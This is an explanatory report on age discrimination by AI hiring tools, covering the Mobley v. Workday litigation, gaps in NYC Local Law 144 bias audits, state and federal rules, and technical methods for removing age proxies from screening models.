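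The plaintiffs also failed to get Workday's bias-testing data. They argued that the company could no longer treat the tests as confidential legal work because it had mentioned them in a published "AI Fact Sheet". According to Maatman and colleagues, Judge Beeler held that saying the tests existed did not open them to inspection. The following month, Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", a claim the plaintiffs cannot check against the test data.

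The plaintiffs won access to some of Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so Judge Beeler thought the reports could show whether the company knew of possible disparities. They include its EEO-1 reports, in which large employers count their staff by job type, race and sex. Those EEO-1 reports don't cover age, so they will be of little use to the older plaintiffs.

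### California law and signs of illness

Judge Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. On June 22, she also allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims under California's employment discrimination law. She did not decide in either ruling whether their allegations were true.

Mobley had made an earlier claim under California law, accusing Workday of helping its customers discriminate. That claim failed in 2024 because he had not identified any employer that discriminated or explained how Workday knew about the discrimination. The new claims accuse Workday of discriminating directly. Judge Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which a company acting for an employer can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is also liable.

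Workday argued that California law should not cover people who live and apply for jobs in other states. But the plaintiffs had alleged that the company designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Judge Lin held that conduct inside the state falls under the state's law wherever the applicant lives, Duane Morris reported. Other courts may not agree, but if they do, applicants across the country could use California law against the many software companies based there.

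The June ruling also dealt with Jill Hughes's claim that hiring algorithms can treat employment gaps and medical leave as signs of illness. Workday objected that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add this theory to their complaint, but Judge Lin found that they had it. She did not decide whether career gaps are a good proxy for illness or whether Workday's tools respond to such gaps.

She removed two other additions because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to make them. One was a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. The other was a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same procedures to choose its own staff.

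### The dispute now before the court

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify the case as a class action as well. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer applicants who resemble current employees. If an employer's staff are mostly young, a tool trained this way could mark down older applicants without being given their ages. Workday disputes that it trains its AI this way.

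Class actions generally include everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out, so a class could be far larger than the present collective. The plaintiffs want classes for race, sex, age and disability. Since the ADEA requires people to join individually, an age class would presumably have to be brought under California law.

Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the classes and the other asking Judge Lin to break up the age collective. It argues that the proposed classes cover millions of people who applied for thousands of openings at hundreds of employers over six years. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny. It says the court would have to examine each job separately to determine whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

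This argument is weaker if the injury is the low score itself, as Judge Lin reasoned in 2025. The main question then is whether the three features worked the same way for different customers.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. This problem was likely from the start, because the administrator had checked only which employers they applied to. Records of the missing scores may still be in customers' files. But Judge Lin put the burden of proof on the plaintiffs, so they could lose on this point even if Workday's software had scored most of them.

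The most serious problem for the age claim is still that the data don't include ages, which Workday says is why the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The 15,000 members can't solve this by supplying their own ages, because all of them should be 40 or over and there would be no younger group to compare them with. The missing ages could be estimated, for example from graduation years, which Judge Lin suggested using in 2025 for a different purpose. Unless the plaintiffs make such an estimate, they will have no measured disparity between older and younger applicants to show her.

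Workday's remaining arguments concern causation. Its comparison of employers with and without the features is weak, for the reasons given earlier, but the plaintiffs' lack of an expert opinion on causation is a real problem. They have to show that the software caused the results, and rejection emails sent in the middle of the night may not be enough once the court considers evidence rather than allegations.

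These are one side's arguments, and Judge Lin has not ruled on them. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few are likely to, because the statistical work would cost far more than most could recover. She could break it up solely because the members' situations differ too much, without deciding whether the tools disadvantage older applicants. A ruling for the plaintiffs would let them continue as a group but would not settle that question either.

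### Three other lawsuits

In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the software did have applicants' ages, because the application form asked for a date of birth. iTutorGroup hired people to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. One applicant discovered the rule by reapplying with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

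That applicant had in effect run a paired-résumé test with one pair, which can be enough to expose a fixed rule. A trained model that takes a few points off for an old degree would be much harder to catch. The settlement set no precedent, and because the software used birth dates directly, nobody had to argue about proxies for age. The case is most relevant to an employer that deliberately sets a graduation-year cut-off to exclude older people.

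*Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in Michigan in 2025, concerns proxies for race rather than age. Arshon Harper, a Black IT worker who applied for about 150 jobs at the broadcaster, alleges that its AI screening software marked him down using details that can stand in for race, such as where he had studied, worked and lived.

Harper sued the employer, Sirius XM, so he avoids two of Mobley's difficulties. He doesn't have to prove that the company was anyone's agent, and it can hardly claim that its applicants' records belong to its customers. A win would support the idea that an AI tool can discriminate through ordinary résumé details. It would not establish that a particular tool discriminates by age, and an employer in an age case could still rely on the ADEA's broader defence.

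The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, take a different approach by relying on consumer-reporting law, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). That law was written with credit and background checks in mind, and it gives people rights to see and correct reports about themselves. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold profiles and scores job applicants without telling them enough about it.

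The Kistler plaintiffs can win without showing that any group of applicants fared worse than another, so a win would not establish that Eightfold's tool discriminates. It could still make age cases easier to bring. Applicants who could obtain their reports would know whether a tool had scored them, and Workday says most members of the Mobley collective cannot show that they were scored. A few thousand scores from people of different ages who had applied for the same jobs could also reveal an age gap, which one person's score can't.

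## What official audits and state rules require, and where they leave out age

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues. The city's Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age. A tool can therefore have an up-to-date audit with excellent results while passing over a large share of older applicants. Several states don't require audits but let people sue over a tool's effects, including those on older applicants.

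### How a New York City audit works

The employer first decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its score or classification, gives that result more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A computer must also have worked out at least some of the inputs or their importance, which excludes a simple filter like the relocation question.

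New York City's law doesn't require an audit if recruiters give the tool's grade the same weight as their own reading of the résumé, and outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that they do. The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job. It doesn't cover software that scans a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. A feature like Workday's Fetch, which brings up past applicants for recruiters, may therefore fall outside the law.

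If the law applies, the employer can't use the tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't keep a list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange one audit for all its customers, but each employer is responsible for making sure an audit took place.

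For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women.

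The rules include an invented example in which a résumé screener advances 48% of men and 47% of women, an impact ratio of 0.98. Among the groups that combine sex and race, only Native American women fall below 0.8, at 0.789. There are only 17 of them, and advancing eight instead of seven would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. The auditor must still report the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission.

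The employer must then post a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

According to the department's guide, Local Law 144 requires no specific action after an audit, so an employer can keep using a tool that gets a bad result. In the rules' other example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. There are only 12 of them, so this could easily be chance, but the law would not require the employer to stop using the tool even if the sample were much larger. The guide refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's Human Rights Law. That law does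 cover age.

### Why an age gap doesn't show up

Local Law 144 leaves out age because its rules borrow their categories from the federal EEO-1 report, which covers race and sex but not age. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments on the rules, which found that industry lobbying also helped keep the law from focusing on other traits, such as disability, pregnancy and age.

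The required figures can hide a very large age gap. Suppose a tool advances 30% of applicants under 40 and 22% of those aged 40 or over, as in the earlier example. If 65% of the women and 55% of the men are under 40, the tool advances 27.2% of women and 26.4% of men. The impact ratio for men is 0.97, which is close to parity. If the tool instead rejected every applicant aged 40 or over, it would advance 19.5% of women and 16.5% of men, and the ratio would be 0.85, still above the four-fifths line.

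The department's guide describes the required calculations as a minimum, so an employer could ask an auditor to add a table for people under and over 40. But the guide also bars "imputed or inferred data" from bias audits, so the auditor would need applicants' real ages and could not estimate them from graduation years.

This ban makes sense because estimated ages can make an impact ratio look better or worse than it is. But it also makes it harder for an employer that has never asked applicants their ages to add age to the official audit. The employer can still estimate ages in a separate analysis, which it wouldn't have to publish.

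### What published audits have examined

Audits of hiring tools predate the New York law. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the public claims of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and found that most disclosed little about how they checked for bias. In 2021, researchers at Northeastern University published an audit of pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants with computer games. The company helped pay for the audit. The researchers had access to its code and confirmed its claim that it tested its models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them, but that rule comes from guidelines that don't cover age.

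Local Law 144 led to many more audits. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours searching for them and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Nearly every audit gave results only for the groups the law requires, so few, if any, reported results by age.

Vendors have practical reasons to leave age out of their audits. No rule requires a figure for age, and most employers don't have their applicants' birth dates. Some employers also avoid asking, because a rejected applicant could use the question as evidence of discrimination. A published age gap would be even more useful to someone suing the vendor. None of these reasons is evidence that the tools treat older applicants fairly.

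The published audits are also weaker than they look for the groups they do cover. About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, while 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so that test couldn't measure how the tool treats people.

Even an audit based on real records may have little to do with the employer that posts it. The rules let employers pool their records even if they were filling different kinds of jobs. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' results. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers whose audits of the same vendor's tools contained many identical figures. A reader of a pooled audit usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it, or what cut-off that employer uses.

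In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to the same group.

In the city's résumé-screening example, the tool advanced 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, and it assessed another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 555/1,431, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. If all 250 were women whom the tool advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.17. For the 17 Native American women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84, depending on the same 250 people.

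On this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely to hold, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they distributed the people whose group was unknown in the same proportions as the known applicants. An age audit based on a voluntary survey would have the same weakness, so it makes sense to publish a similar range with the result.

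Some companies still drew broad conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An older applicant reading this could reasonably think that somebody had checked for age bias, though the law didn't require it.

### How many employers comply

It is hard to tell how many employers are breaking the law. In the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may have broken the law, or they may not have used a tool that the law covers. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit doesn't show whether they broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

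These figures are from the law's early days, but later reviews were not much more encouraging. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also found 2024 follow-ups for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit each year a tool is in use.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller released an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and that 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to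 the employer.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditors' independence, the data they used and where the results appeared. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

All 32 companies had already published audits. The department found their names in work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed problems in published audits, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

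The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it refused to look into why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This makes the promised improvements less useful, since an applicant can't complain about a tool she doesn't know the employer is using. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

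Employers may still take Local Law 144 more seriously now, because fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But even full compliance with Local Law 144 would produce no figures on age.

### State laws that do reach age

The five states below rely mainly on discrimination law, which protects older applicants already.

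| State rule | Is age covered? | Are proxies defined? | Does testing help a defendant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, regulations in force since October 2025 | Yes, from 40 | Yes | It can, and a lack of testing can hurt |
| Illinois, HB 3773, in force since January 2026 | Yes, from 40 | No, but the law names zip codes | The law doesn't mention testing |
| New Jersey, rules in force since December 2025 | Yes | The rules focus on effects | Not a defence in itself |
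| Connecticut, SB 5, discrimination clauses in force since October 2026 | Yes, through existing law | Not in those clauses | A court may consider it |
| Colorado, SB 26-189, in force from January 2027 | Yes, through existing law | No | The law doesn't mention testing |

California's regulations come closest to describing a tool that discriminates by age without ever receiving it. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, and forbid employers to use a proxy that discriminates. They don't specify how close the correlation must be. Graduation year and length of work history would probably count, but a court would have to decide whether a weaker correlate, such as an AOL email address, does too.

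Illinois makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment or hiring. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Zip codes are mainly a proxy for race, so an older applicant would rely on the ban on discriminatory effects. That ban could cover a tool that marks down applicants with old graduation dates, even though the statute doesn't mention graduation dates.

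New Jersey's rules could matter more in practice. An employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Even then, it can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. New Jersey applies this test to both age and race, whereas the ADEA requires an employer to show only a reasonable factor other than age. In an earlier example, removing graduation year from a model lowered its accuracy by one percentage point but raised the share of older applicants selected from 22% to 27%. In New Jersey, the model without graduation year could count as a less discriminatory alternative and defeat the employer's defence.

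In Connecticut, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026) amended the state's employment discrimination law so that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination complaint. According to BABL AI, an auditing firm, the act also lets the state's human rights commission or a court consider evidence of anti-bias testing. They can take into account the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). California's regulations list the same considerations.

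An employer accused of age discrimination might produce a recent Local Law 144 audit with good results, but an audit whose scope is limited to sex and race provides little evidence about older applicants. A test of the vendor's previous model would also be weak evidence, because it isn't recent. An employer that wants its testing to help in an age case should test for age and keep a record of what it did about the results.

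In the Mobley case, Workday kept its bias tests confidential as legal work. A company normally can't rely on test results in its defence without disclosing the tests to the other side. Employers therefore have to choose between private tests, which might reveal a problem without giving plaintiffs evidence of it, and tests they can later use in court.

### Colorado's change of course

Colorado replaced the most ambitious of these laws before it took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including discrimination based on age. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the earlier one "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News (2026)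 that he might have been "a little bit ahead of my time".

The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly requires companies to tell people how a tool was used in a decision about them. It covers more tools than New York City's law, because a tool's output only has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome. A company that rejects the accountant with the help of such a tool must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. She can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.

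She can also correct mistakes in that data, and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the tool.

These rights are useful, but they won't let her find out whether the tool gives older people lower scores. She might learn that it used her "education history", but not that "BA, 1994" lowered her score by three points. The right to correct data won't help either, because the date is accurate. A human reviewer could reverse the decision on her application, but the tool would keep scoring other applicants' dates the same way.

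Colorado's law may help applicants more in deciding whom to sue. Both the employer and the developer can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and courts must divide responsibility according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. The law voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. The Mobley plaintiffs had to argue that Workday was its customers' agent, while a Colorado applicant could cite the provision on developer liability.

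Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure rules, but applicants keep their existing right to sue for discrimination. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, the same is true in Connecticut, where applicants must be told about AI tools.

### The federal government's retreat

While these states were writing rules about discriminatory effects, the federal government was cutting back its own enforcement against them. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give such cases low priority, and told the Justice Department and the EEOC to reassess their pending ones. It also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws, and named age as one of the traits those laws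 might protect.

The EEOC removed its guidance on AI and disparate impact from its website in January 2025, although that guidance covered Title VII, not age. In September the Associated Press reported that the agency was closing its remaining disparate impact complaints. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the *Uniform Guidelines* and the EEOC's proposal to rescind them continued the same policy.

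The administration mainly argues, as the Justice Department's opinion does, that liability for unequal results pushes employers to hire by race. Supporters also object to treating a statistical gap as a sign of wrongdoing, because groups may differ in their qualifications or in the jobs they apply for.

Both arguments are weaker for age. The Constitution restricts decisions based on race much more tightly than those based on age. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the ADEA doesn't stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. An employer that adjusted its tool to help older applicants would not break the ADEA, though it might break a state law that also protects younger people. Because the ADEA gives employers a broader defence, an employer can never lose an age case on a gap in the figures alone.

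Opponents of the order argue that without disparate impact claims, many unnecessary barriers would go unchallenged because nobody could prove intent. This argument is especially strong for screening software. Mobley's age claim against Workday survived only as a disparate impact claim. If only intentional discrimination counted, a vendor that hadn't meant to discriminate could avoid liability for a tool that had learned to mark down applicants who earned their degrees long ago.

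An executive order can't repeal the ADEA or stop private suits. An older applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but after 60 days she can sue even if the agency has done nothing. She does lose the possible help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins. The Mobley plaintiffs have had to seek such records from one employer after another.

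## How to reduce the effect, and what each remedy costs

The easiest way to stop a tool from marking down "BA, 1994" is to delete the year before the tool scores the résumé. Nobody has to know the applicant's age or retrain the model, as long as the model can handle a missing date. But other details on the résumé also correlate with age. Dealing with those requires changes to the tool's settings, performance records for past hires, or the ages of the people in the training data.

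### Removing dates

Some states restrict what employers can ask. Connecticut's *An Act Deterring Age Discrimination in Employment Applications* (2021) bars them from asking for an applicant's age, date of birth, or dates of school attendance or graduation on an initial application. It makes exceptions when the job genuinely requires the information or another law does.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Job Application Fairness Act* (2023), in force since July 2024, bans the same questions. According to the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion ("INFO") #9B* (2024), the ban extends to questions that reveal age indirectly, such as which election an applicant first voted in. An employer can still require a résumé but must tell applicants they may remove their birth date and school dates. An employer that corrects a first violation within 15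 business days pays no penalty, and later violations can be fined up to $2,500.

Federal law is looser. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, asking for a date of birth on an application does not by itself violate the ADEA, but forms that ask for it will get close scrutiny.

The Connecticut and Colorado provisions limit what an employer can ask for, but they don't stop the accountant from volunteering "BA, 1994" or a tool from scoring it. Neither mentions job dates, so an employer can probably still ask for a work history that goes back to 1994. Colorado's ban on indirect questions might cover a request for the date of someone's first job, though.

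Letting applicants decide whether to remove dates also creates a new clue to their age. Suppose 60% of the 400 older applicants in the earlier pool remove their dates, and 10% of the 600 younger ones do. Of the 300 résumés without dates, 240 would belong to older people, so a model could learn to penalise missing dates.

It is better to delete graduation dates from everyone's résumé, but in the earlier example work history alone still preserved 69% of the recruiters' penalty. Removing job dates as well would hide more about age, but it would also hide whether someone last ran a payroll in 2025 or 2005. A reasonable compromise is for the parser to replace dates with the facts the job requires, such as "has prepared accounts in the past three years", and to stop counting experience at ten years. The accountant would then look much like a 35-year-old with the same skills, although the tool could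 still distinguish both from a 25-year-old.

Deleting a variable can increase the disparity, so the employer should retest the tool after any deletion. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two variables acted together as a proxy. Deleting one and retraining the model raised the measured disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%.

### Dropping caps and penalties the job does not need

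Experience caps, heavy weighting of recent experience and penalties for old career gaps are usually easy to remove because somebody wrote them into the settings or the prompt, but deciding which ones to keep is harder.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest asking anyone who uses an algorithm to give a plausible causal explanation of why its most important variables predict the outcome. They don't ask for proof, because causes are hard to establish. For a tax accountant, a penalty for a recent employment gap might pass this test because tax rules change every year, but a penalty for an old gap would not.

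An employer can justify a cap on experience by saying that people with more than seven years get bored and leave, which sounds reasonable whether or not it is true. The employer would do better to check how long such people have stayed in the past. If the real concern is that they will want more money, the employer can put the salary in the posting and let applicants decide whether to apply. Removing the cap will probably give recruiters more applications to read.

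An employer can sometimes replace a doubtful proxy with a direct measure, such as a current licence or a short test. Prince and Schwarcz warn that giving a model more data can backfire, because the model may use it to identify the protected group more accurately, and applicants lose some privacy. A single test score carries less of this risk than an applicant's social media history.

Changing the settings won't remove a penalty the model learned from past decisions. Some employers, including Dayforce's customers, can't change the grading factors either.

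### Training on job performance

If a model learned to predict whom recruiters interviewed, its developer can retrain it to predict who did the job well. For accountants, the new label might be the number of errors auditors found in their work. This removes the recruiters' opinions from the label, but a poorly chosen label can bring similar opinions back.

Managers' ratings are the easiest performance data to get, but a manager who thinks older people are slow may give them lower ratings for the same work. Whether someone was promoted within two years could be a worse measure, because some people near retirement don't want a promotion and others are never offered one. How long people stay in the job is a poor measure of how well they work.

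Even a perfect measure of job performance covers only the people the employer hired. If interviewers held older applicants to a higher standard, the older people they chose will tend to be better than their résumés suggest, and a model could learn to overrate old degrees. There may also be too few older hires to learn from. At Texas Roadhouse, a sample of 1,000 hires would include only about 16 people over 40. The employer also has to wait, perhaps a year or more, to learn how its hires performed.

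### Training with age in order to remove it

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to remove proxy effects without banning the proxies. As Prince and Schwarcz explain it, the developer includes the protected attribute when training the model, then assigns everyone the average value of that attribute when calculating scores.

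In the earlier example, adding age to the training data changes the weight on years since graduation from −0.017 to zero, because the weight on age then accounts for the recruiters' full penalty of 0.02 points a year.

The developer then scores every applicant as if they were 40, the average age in this example.

| Model | Weight on each year since graduation | Weight on each year of age | Gap between equally skilled 30- and 55-year-olds |
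|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without age | −0.017 | None | 0.43 points |
| Trained with age, scored at true ages | 0 | −0.02 | 0.50 points |
| Trained with age, everyone scored as 40 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 points |

Everyone loses the same 0.8 points, so the penalty no longer affects anyone's rank. It also no longer matters whether a 54-year-old graduated at 22 or 32. The developer needs the ages of the people in the training data, but the finished tool works without new applicants' ages.

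*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2019) presents a related method for nonlinear models. It calculates an applicant's score at many different ages and takes a weighted average. The paper proves that, with enough data, this recovers the fair ratings apart from a constant that is the same for everyone. The proof assumes that bias adds to an otherwise fair rating an amount that depends only on the protected attribute, and that the model can represent how the ratings were produced. According to *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the method is equivalent to ordinary training when discrimination has not affected the data.

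The first assumption may not hold for résumé screening. A recruiter reading the accountant's résumé can see that she graduated in 1994 but not when she was born. If recruiters subtracted 0.02 points for each year since graduation, rather than each year of age, the model would still put the weight on graduation year after the developer added age, and scoring everyone as 40 would change nothing. Grabowicz and colleagues describe the same problem with loan clerks who can't see an applicant's race and use a postcode instead. The developer could also give everyone the same graduation year, but would lose any useful information in the year.

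Altenburger and Ho warn that Pope and Sydnor's technique may be unsuitable when the disparity comes from biased outcomes. Prince and Schwarcz cite this warning and recommend the technique mainly for cases in which the protected attribute really does predict what the employer wants. The worked example shows that the technique can also remove bias from labels, but only if the bias depends on age itself.

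The method can also remove too much. In the earlier variation, skill rose by 0.01 points per year of age, and the tool had no direct measure of skill. A fair score would put the average 55-year-old 0.25 points ahead of the average 30-year-old. The corrected model gives them equal scores because it averages out the benefit of age along with the penalty. Older applicants still fare better than under the uncorrected model, which put them behind.

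The calculation also needs a lot of data, because age and years since graduation are so closely related. If ratings vary by about one point for unrelated reasons, 400 past applicants would give a margin of error of about ±0.02 on the weight for graduation year, which is as large as the recruiters' penalty. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which one variable is an exact copy of another. Both then predict the outcome equally well, so nobody can tell from their weights which is the proxy.

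Prince and Schwarcz also warn that an employer who learns how strongly age predicts an outcome may be tempted to use age on purpose. It would be safer for the vendor to hold the ages and give the employer only the finished scores.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate and still pass different applicants. A developer can therefore train many versions, with different inputs or random starting points, and choose from those that predict about equally well the one with the smallest gap in pass rates between older and younger applicants.

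Results from Anzenberg and colleagues suggest that choosing the fairest of several equally accurate models can reduce disparities considerably, at least for race. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini each had a 76% chance of scoring a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, but their lowest impact ratios between racial groups were 0.774, 0.640 and 0.786 respectively. The study compared three finished products, so it doesn't show how often developers would find a fairer version of their own model if they looked for one.

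A search can appear to succeed by luck. If fifty models all have a true selection rate of 22% for older applicants, and the developer tests each on a different group of 400 older applicants, the highest measured rate will be about 27% on average. The developer should therefore test the model with the best result again on new applicants.

It should also check other groups. Of the nine general language models in the study, Deepseek R1 had the smallest racial gap but the largest gap between men and women. GPT-4o had almost no gap between men and women but a large racial gap.

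*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* favours making plaintiffs search for a less discriminatory model once a dispute begins, as long as they can get the testing data. The Mobley plaintiffs have not been able to get it, so such a rule would help them only if courts also made vendors hand over more data.

### Instructing or editing a language model

An employer that uses a general language model usually can't retrain it but can change the prompt. Anzenberg and colleagues' sample prompt listed race among the traits to ignore, but the lowest racial impact ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. The instruction clearly did not close the gaps. It may have helped, but the study did not compare results with and without it.

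Adding "age" to the list has no drawback, but it may not achieve much. The same prompt includes an instruction to give recent experience more weight, and a model can hardly follow it without affecting people whose best work was long ago. It seems more promising to tell the model specifically to ignore graduation years, not to deduct points for extra experience, and to ignore gaps that ended more than five years ago. The employer can test each instruction with matched résumés.

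A developer with access to the model's internal calculations can try to remove the effect of age from them. The developer runs older and younger versions of the same résumés through the model, measures the average difference in those calculations, and subtracts it when scoring real applicants. Employers that reach the model only through a vendor's service can't do this. The edit might also remove credit for seniority, because age and seniority go together in most of the text a model learns from. A tester should check that removing a required skill still lowers the score and that relevant experience still raises it.

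Correcting a model's bias against a group can make it favour that group instead. Castleman and colleagues found that some models favoured Black candidates and women for certain jobs, including software engineering, and suggested "over-alignment" as the explanation. Their study didn't cover age, so an employer shouldn't assume that a model corrected for racial bias treats older applicants fairly, or that any remaining age effect favours younger ones.

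### Whether an employer may use age this way

US law leaves more room to correct for age than for race. In *General Dynamics Land Systems, Inc. v. Cline* (2004), the company and a union had agreed to end health benefits for future retirees, except for current workers who were at least 50, and workers in their forties sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the ADEA forbids favouring the young over the old but not the reverse. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also allows favouring an older person over a younger one, even if the younger person is over 40.

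Unlike the ADEA, Title VII protects White people and men as well as minorities and women, as the Supreme Court held in 1976 (Mondaq, *ADEA Does Not Prohibit Discrimination in Favor of Older Workers*). A developer who used race to change applicants' scores could therefore face a claim from the people whose scores fell. Prince and Schwarcz doubt whether even Pope and Sydnor's method is clearly legal, because it uses a protected attribute to prevent discrimination based on that attribute.

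*Cline* protects an age correction only if it helps older applicants. If the past ratings favoured older people, perhaps because recruiters valued maturity, scoring everyone as 40 would remove that advantage. An older applicant could then argue that the employer had used age to lower her score. A developer should check whether the correction would raise or lower older applicants' scores before applying it. *Cline* was about health benefits, so it doesn't directly settle how a court would treat a training method.

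Workers under 40 can also sue for age discrimination in Washington, DC, and 18 states, including New York, Connecticut and New Jersey, according to Mondaq's *When You Are Young They Assume the Pitfalls of Reverse Age Discrimination*. New Jersey's highest court allowed such a claim against a bank but said the employee faced a "heavy" burden, according to Appellate Law NJ. A vendor that sells one model nationwide has to consider these laws as well as the ADEA. Removing graduation dates from every résumé carries much less legal risk than giving older applicants extra points.

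Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that regulators should require companies to disclose their algorithms but otherwise leave training procedures alone. Developers could then use age data to remove age's influence, and regulators could check that they had.

### Whether correction lowers accuracy

Employers may worry that a corrected tool will choose worse people. The answer depends on what they use to measure accuracy.

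Suppose that in the worked example, applicants' skill has a standard deviation of 1 point and the old ratings depend only on skill and the age penalty. The model trained without age explains 99% of the variation in the ratings and 95% of the variation in skill. After Pope and Sydnor's correction, it explains 95% of the variation in the ratings and all of the variation in skill. An employer that compared the two models using the old ratings would think the correction had made the tool worse, even though it predicts skill better.

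Grabowicz and colleagues therefore judge a model trained on possibly biased data by how well it predicts fair decisions. Outside a simulation, nobody has a perfect record of fair decisions, but good data on job performance come closer than recruiters' ratings.

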